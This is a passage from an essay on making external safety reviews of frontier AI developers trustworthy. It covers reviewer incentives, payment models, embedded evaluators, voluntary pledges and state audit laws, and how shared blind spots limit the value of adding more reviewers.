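This weakens the threat that kept the Gujarat auditors honest. Suppose a reviewer expects a favourable report to earn him $50,000 worth of goodwill from a company. Checkers recheck one report in five, and a reviewer caught slanting the findings loses $400,000 of future work. If a recheck always exposes the slant, his expected loss from slanting is $80,000, so he reports honestly. If half of slanted reports pass as fair judgement when rechecked, his expected loss falls to $40,000, and he gains by slanting.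 The checkers would then have to recheck more than a quarter of all reports to deter him.

A second team can still properly recheck much of a safety review. For example, it can run the same test on the same saved copy of the model with the same scaffold and see whether it gets the same score. It is harder for the team to determine whether the scaffold was good enough.

Who pays also seems to influence reviewers whose work consists of judgement. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings of the same bonds by Moody's and S&P. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued the bonds, while S&P still charged investors, and Moody's ratings were higher. When S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. This wasn't an experiment, and other things changed in those years, but a bond rating resembles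 a safety conclusion more than a soot reading does, because it depends more on judgement.

Random assignment would be harder to copy because so few organisations can review a frontier model. Gujarat had many auditors and hundreds of plants. With four reviewers and five AI companies, each reviewer would soon meet the same company again and might want to stay on good terms with it. Central payment looks easier. Several companies could pay into a fund managed by a regulator or foundation. No company could then punish a reviewer by withholding a fee, though it could still withhold access.

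Managers at the Gujarat plants also knew that the regulator would read the audits and could act on them. A review that goes only to a board will change the company's behaviour if the directors are willing to delay a release over it.

### Pledges and laws

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. McCandlish described METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic as separate from that commitment but a good illustration of why evaluators help. After an Anthropic announcement that described fuller access, Jurkovic and colleagues expected METR's future reviews to have different terms from the October one.

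An embedded evaluator can see a problem while there is time to act on it, instead of sixteen weeks later, and can hear about doubts that nobody wrote down. But she will eat lunch with the people she is assessing and depend on them for help with the company's systems, so favours may make her lenient, as they can with an internal evaluator. Rotating evaluators between companies would limit this, but they would leave just as they were learning how the company works.

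On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. Anthropic and OpenAI already have board committees for safety, so for them the external auditor is the larger commitment. The audit's value depends on who chooses the auditor and whether the auditor reports to the board or to the managers who supplied the evidence.

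Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, and California has opted for a registry of AI auditors. A law can stop a company from skipping its audit, but it doesn't ensure that the audit is accurate. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, and auditors still reported most of the plants over the particulate limit as compliant. A registry could do more if it recorded how well each auditor's past findings had held up when rechecked, because a company that wanted a lenient auditor would rather not have that record published.

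Federal law might displace some of these rules. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law, according to Nathan Calvin, whose criticism thezvi relays. thezvi thought the draft wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have replaced so much state law.

### Reviewers interpret too

A sceptical director could object that outside review only adds another expert she can't check, since she is no better able to judge METR than Anthropic's safety lead. METR also had to interpret the evidence, and it reported that its own team disagreed about how much Anthropic had sped up.

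She doesn't have to, as long as the two tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses a serious fault 20% of the time. The middle column below assumes their misses are unrelated. The last column assumes that one fault in ten is invisible to all of them because they use the same tests or data, and that their other misses are unrelated.

| Number of reviewers | All miss it, unrelated errors | All miss it, some shared errors |
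|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% |

The second reviewer helps in both cases, but the third adds almost nothing if the reviewers share a blind spot, even if all of them are honest and competent.

METR's estimate of the speed-up used Anthropic's own benchmark scores, combined in Anthropic's version of a public index, so if those scores are wrong, part of METR's analysis is too. METR also had Anthropic employees' reports that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR's own trials had shown that people estimate this badly. However, thezvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. The team changed its mind after seeing the data, so it probably wasn't just repeating what it thought before.

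METR's funding and resources could also bias its reviews. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies provide it with access to models and tokens, the units of model use they normally sell, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company that disliked a review could be slower to provide these next time, which gives METR a reason to soften its criticism. METR still disputed Anthropic's threshold two weeks before the company's share listing. Donors may create the opposite bias, since people who fund research into AI's dangers may prefer a reviewer who finds them.

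A company that can block publication can mislead readers even if every reviewer is honest. If it commissions four reviews and vetoes the two that criticise it, the public sees only the two favourable ones. METR's October review appeared with its criticisms, so Anthropic didn't veto it. A director can easily check whether the company blocked other reviews by asking for every review it has commissioned, including any it never published.

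When a board pays for a second opinion, it should choose someone whose mistakes are likely to differ from the first reviewer's. If METR has spent weeks with Anthropic's logs and staff, the second reviewer could work with only the model and build new tests without seeing Anthropic's results. That reviewer would know less than METR about how Anthropic works, but would be less likely to be misled by an error in Anthropic's data.
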